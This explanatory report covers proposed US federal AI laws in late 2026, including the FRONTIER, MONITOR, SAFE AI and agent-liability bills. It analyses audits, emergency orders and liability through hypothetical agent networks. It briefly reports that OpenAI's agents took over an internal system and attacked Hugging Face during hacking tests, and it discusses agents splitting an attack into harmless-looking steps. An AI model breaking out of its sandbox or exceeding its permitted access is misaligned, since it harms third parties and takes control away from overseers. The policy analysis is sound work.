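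On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, heads it, and its members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. The Force met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the target dates that the White House then announced. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

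CNA's account of the White House statement mentions no penalty for a company that misses a date. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted in October that nothing the government had released gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. A late company would mainly risk bad publicity and a worse relationship with the administration. If it falsely told customers that it had an outside auditor, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, without completing an audit by then.

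The Force may ask for more. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested in an October interview that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also pointed to existing product liability law. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report is due in early February 2027.

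The accord covers the kind of failure behind the July attack on Hugging Face, but it does not bind X, Y or Z in the warehouse example because none of them signed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill with binding audits. It divides developers into three tiers and adds duties at each one.

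| Developer | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
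| Very large frontier | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The spending test partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their size. The federal proposal would cover many start-ups that fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. It would not cover a laboratory that has spent billions and sold almost nothing, because a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

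The annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, since both check whether a company followed its own framework. The penalties are much heavier, at up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that skipped a $2 million audit could therefore owe more than that by the third day.

For very large developers, the verifier must also judge whether the framework is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose M expects a new model to bring $50 billion of benefits, and a verifier estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well, and M would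 have good reason to hire a verifier whose estimates tend to be low.

The bill includes some protection against this. A verifier must prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence. It must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so M cannot ask for changes to a finished report before officials see it. The verifier must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information undermines an earlier finding. It can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards.

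People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue a licensed verifier for negligence. They would have to prove that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Without this immunity, few organisations might be willing to do the work, and none could pay for a $1 billion disaster anyway. But with it, a verifier's main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing its licence.

M would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations within 14 days. The bill penalizes missing or misleading reports, but not a refusal to make the recommended changes, though regulations could add a duty to make them. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

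### Incident reports and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal system. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 8 July, three days before the attack began. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI might have argued that it had regained control by shutting the system down.

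If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its development or use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. After that, the secretary would need written findings for a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing on a provisional order, but it could not go to court until the order became final, except to bring constitutional claims. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

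These orders could be much narrower than a general shutdown. For example, the secretary could stop M's model from running unsupervised cybersecurity tests while hospitals continued to use it for appointments. An order would normally cover modified copies of the model. It could also bind another company that knew about the order and took part in the prohibited use, so X might have to stop using M's model even though X has no regular duties under the bill.

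The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would partly address the Cato Institute's complaint about how the administration used export controls against Anthropic.

The original bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, probably including the Illinois audit requirement. It would preserve ordinary negligence law and state rules for companies that only use AI. Trahan has since revised the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her changes would also expand incident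 reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

### Approval before release and government testers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals that go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A dash in the table marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not cover.

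| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that train models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
| Who tests or checks | Outside auditors and, for the largest companies, licensed verifiers | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Who may block a release | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | The government, which must approve the model first | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
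| Liability | No new right for victims to sue developers | – | Developers liable for their models' unintended acts against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden on three subjects; kept in Trahan's revision | Kept | Kept |
| Start | Emergency powers at once; audits after a year; verifiers later | – | Emergency powers almost at once; most other rules after 18 months |

Of the three, MONITOR most resembles drug approval. Its main advantage is that the government could keep a model off the market without first proving that a catastrophe was imminent. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law to require them.

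Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that private testers could replace government reviews, because the testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his bill, under which the National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a model before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This default would protect developers from a slow agency, but it could also let an untested model out because the agency was short of staff. Congress ended a similar default for new drugs in 1962.

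The SAFE AI Act would address Gottheimer's concern by having government staff test models against government standards, both before companies used them internally and before release. M could no longer pass by setting itself an easy threshold. The draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, or require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

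### The warehouse network under these bills

As far as their published terms show, none of the three bills would give X regular duties just for running a network of other companies' agents. The bills differ more in whether they cover harm that arises between agents.

The FRONTIER Act is better suited to attacks by groups of agents than to accidents caused by miscommunication among them. Suppose agents from X, Y and Z manage a city's electricity in winter, and the ambiguous date from the earlier example causes a blackout that does $2 billion of damage. This exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which is similar to Illinois's. But a misread date involves no weapon, cyberattack, serious crime or escape from control, so M's framework would probably not have to address it. If several agents each carried out part of a cyberattack, the bill could cover M's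 model as long as it contributed materially.

An approval system like MONITOR's would have the same difficulty as any test of a single model, unless the verifiers also tested models in groups. Government evaluators might find group testing easier, because with access to two rival companies' unreleased models they could run them together, if the companies' confidentiality rules allowed it.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could do more for victims. In the earlier case, $10 million of warehouse goods were ruined and Z had only $1 million. If Z's agent ran on M's model, the owner of the goods might be able to claim from M, which could pay in full. M would also have a reason to make its model ask about ambiguous dates. But the owner would still have to show whose model acted in an unintended way. The mistake might have been in the message from Y's agent, which might have run on a competitor's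 model. M could also have to pay for harm that happened because Z had removed a safeguard. The retailer that received too many cartons might get nothing, since it was a customer and perhaps not a third party.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to extend the federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to companies whose agents break into computers. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would set separate rules for operators and developers, according to MeriTalk.

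An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking, even if the operator did not intend the break-in. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences. MeriTalk does not mention a new right for victims to sue, although the existing statute lets some victims do so.

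In the Hugging Face case, this would remove the problem that no one at OpenAI intended the attack. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it had reason to know about them. The dispute would be over whether its sandbox and its response to the earlier alerts were reasonable, a kind of question courts regularly answer in negligence cases.

The rule for operators is harder to apply. A person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it, but it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to do this. A court could examine the agent's written reasoning, or it could follow Ayres and Balkin and ask what a reasonable person would have done in the agent's place. The second approach seems more workable because written reasoning is not always reliable. Congress could avoid the problem by asking only whether the operator was reckless.

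If X sends a task to Z, and Z's agent breaks into a supplier's computers, Z is the obvious operator. X would be liable only if a court decided that X was also operating Z's agent, or that X, as a developer, had failed to build reasonable safeguards into its own agent. The bill could also miss an attack in which each agent performs one harmless-looking step. Conspiracy law may not cover this, because it normally requires an agreement between people or companies, not between their programs. Accidents like the wrong order or the burst pipes fall outside the bill because they involve no hacking.

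### Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, released as a discussion draft on 29 June, is the only one of these proposals that directly regulates a handoff. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that it is mainly a consumer protection and competition bill. It would require online platforms with at least 50 million American users to let people use their own agents. For example, a shopper could use an independent assistant on Amazon, which Amazon tried to prevent in its case against Perplexity.

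The provider of such an agent would first have to register it with the FTC. The agent would then owe duties of loyalty to its user, similar to those that a lawyer owes a client:

- It must protect the user's data.
- It must record its actions as it takes them and let the user see the records.
- It must not favour itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.
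- It must not delegate its authority to another agent without express permission, which the user can withdraw.

If a householder asked X's agent to buy a heater on a large shopping platform, X would need her permission before its agent passed the job to Y's, and she could cancel that permission later. If Y's agent bought the wrong heater, she could at least see from X's records that X had involved Y. The draft's value would depend on how specific the permission had to be. If she could agree once to "any suitable partner", most users would probably click through and learn nothing about Y or Z.

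The duties protect the user, so a neighbour whose flat flooded because of the agents' mistake would have to rely on other law. They also apply only to agents that represent users on large platforms, which may leave out the retailer's warehouse system. Even if every agent in a chain followed its instructions, a user might still suffer a loss that no single provider caused. The records would make such a loss easier to trace, but the draft does not appear to make one company responsible for the whole chain.

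Independent certifiers could check whether an agent met these duties, and a certificate would create a rebuttable presumption in the provider's favour. Goodman warns that it is technically very hard to keep agents faithful to their users and to verify that they have been. The record and delegation rules look easier to enforce than the general duty of loyalty, because an investigator can check whether a log or a permission exists.

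### Cost, competition and industry influence

Opponents of new rules worry about the cost, especially for small companies. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte reply that the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds let smaller developers avoid the paperwork. The audits should be affordable, since three annual audits at $2 million each would cost 0.6% of the $1 billion that a company must spend on AI over three years before it needs one. A 30-day delay could cost far more, about $500 million for a company that expected to earn that much each month from a new model. The cost objection therefore matters more for MONITOR than for an audit law.

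Competition with China comes up in two arguments. Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, said that fifty different state laws could make the country fall behind China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That supports having one national law, but the newer bills would only partly solve the problem because they would let stricter state laws stand. Kupor argues that slowing American companies would not stop foreign adversaries. This is a serious objection to the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of models' abilities, but a much weaker one to incident reports, which need not delay a release.

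Hawley worries more about the large companies' influence and opposes giving them an antitrust exemption or a role in writing the rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, similarly asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws. Their criticism applies most clearly to the accord, because the signatories will develop its standards themselves. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would be more independent, though very large developers could still choose among them. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

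Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's start date its biggest problem. If the president signed it in June 2027, most of its rules would not apply until December 2028. The FRONTIER Act would not take effect much faster for the largest developers. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Some delay is sensible, since evaluators need training and the EU had to postpone its rules partly because standards were late. But a duty to report incidents needs much less preparation, so Congress could start it sooner.

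### Prospects in the next Congress

Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu still wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems. But Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

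The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and he has repeatedly rejected new regulation. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create some openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

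Audit requirements may have the best chance of becoming law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside auditing. The six companies have agreed to hire auditors under the accord, which allows that its measures may later become law. Several AI executives have also called for regulation, but they may not accept licensing or broader liability.

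A more modest bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, may matter more for agent networks. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler announced it in September. It would ask NIST to write guidelines on how organisations can track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Companies might be free to ignore the guidelines, but courts could still take them into account, as with NIST's other documents.
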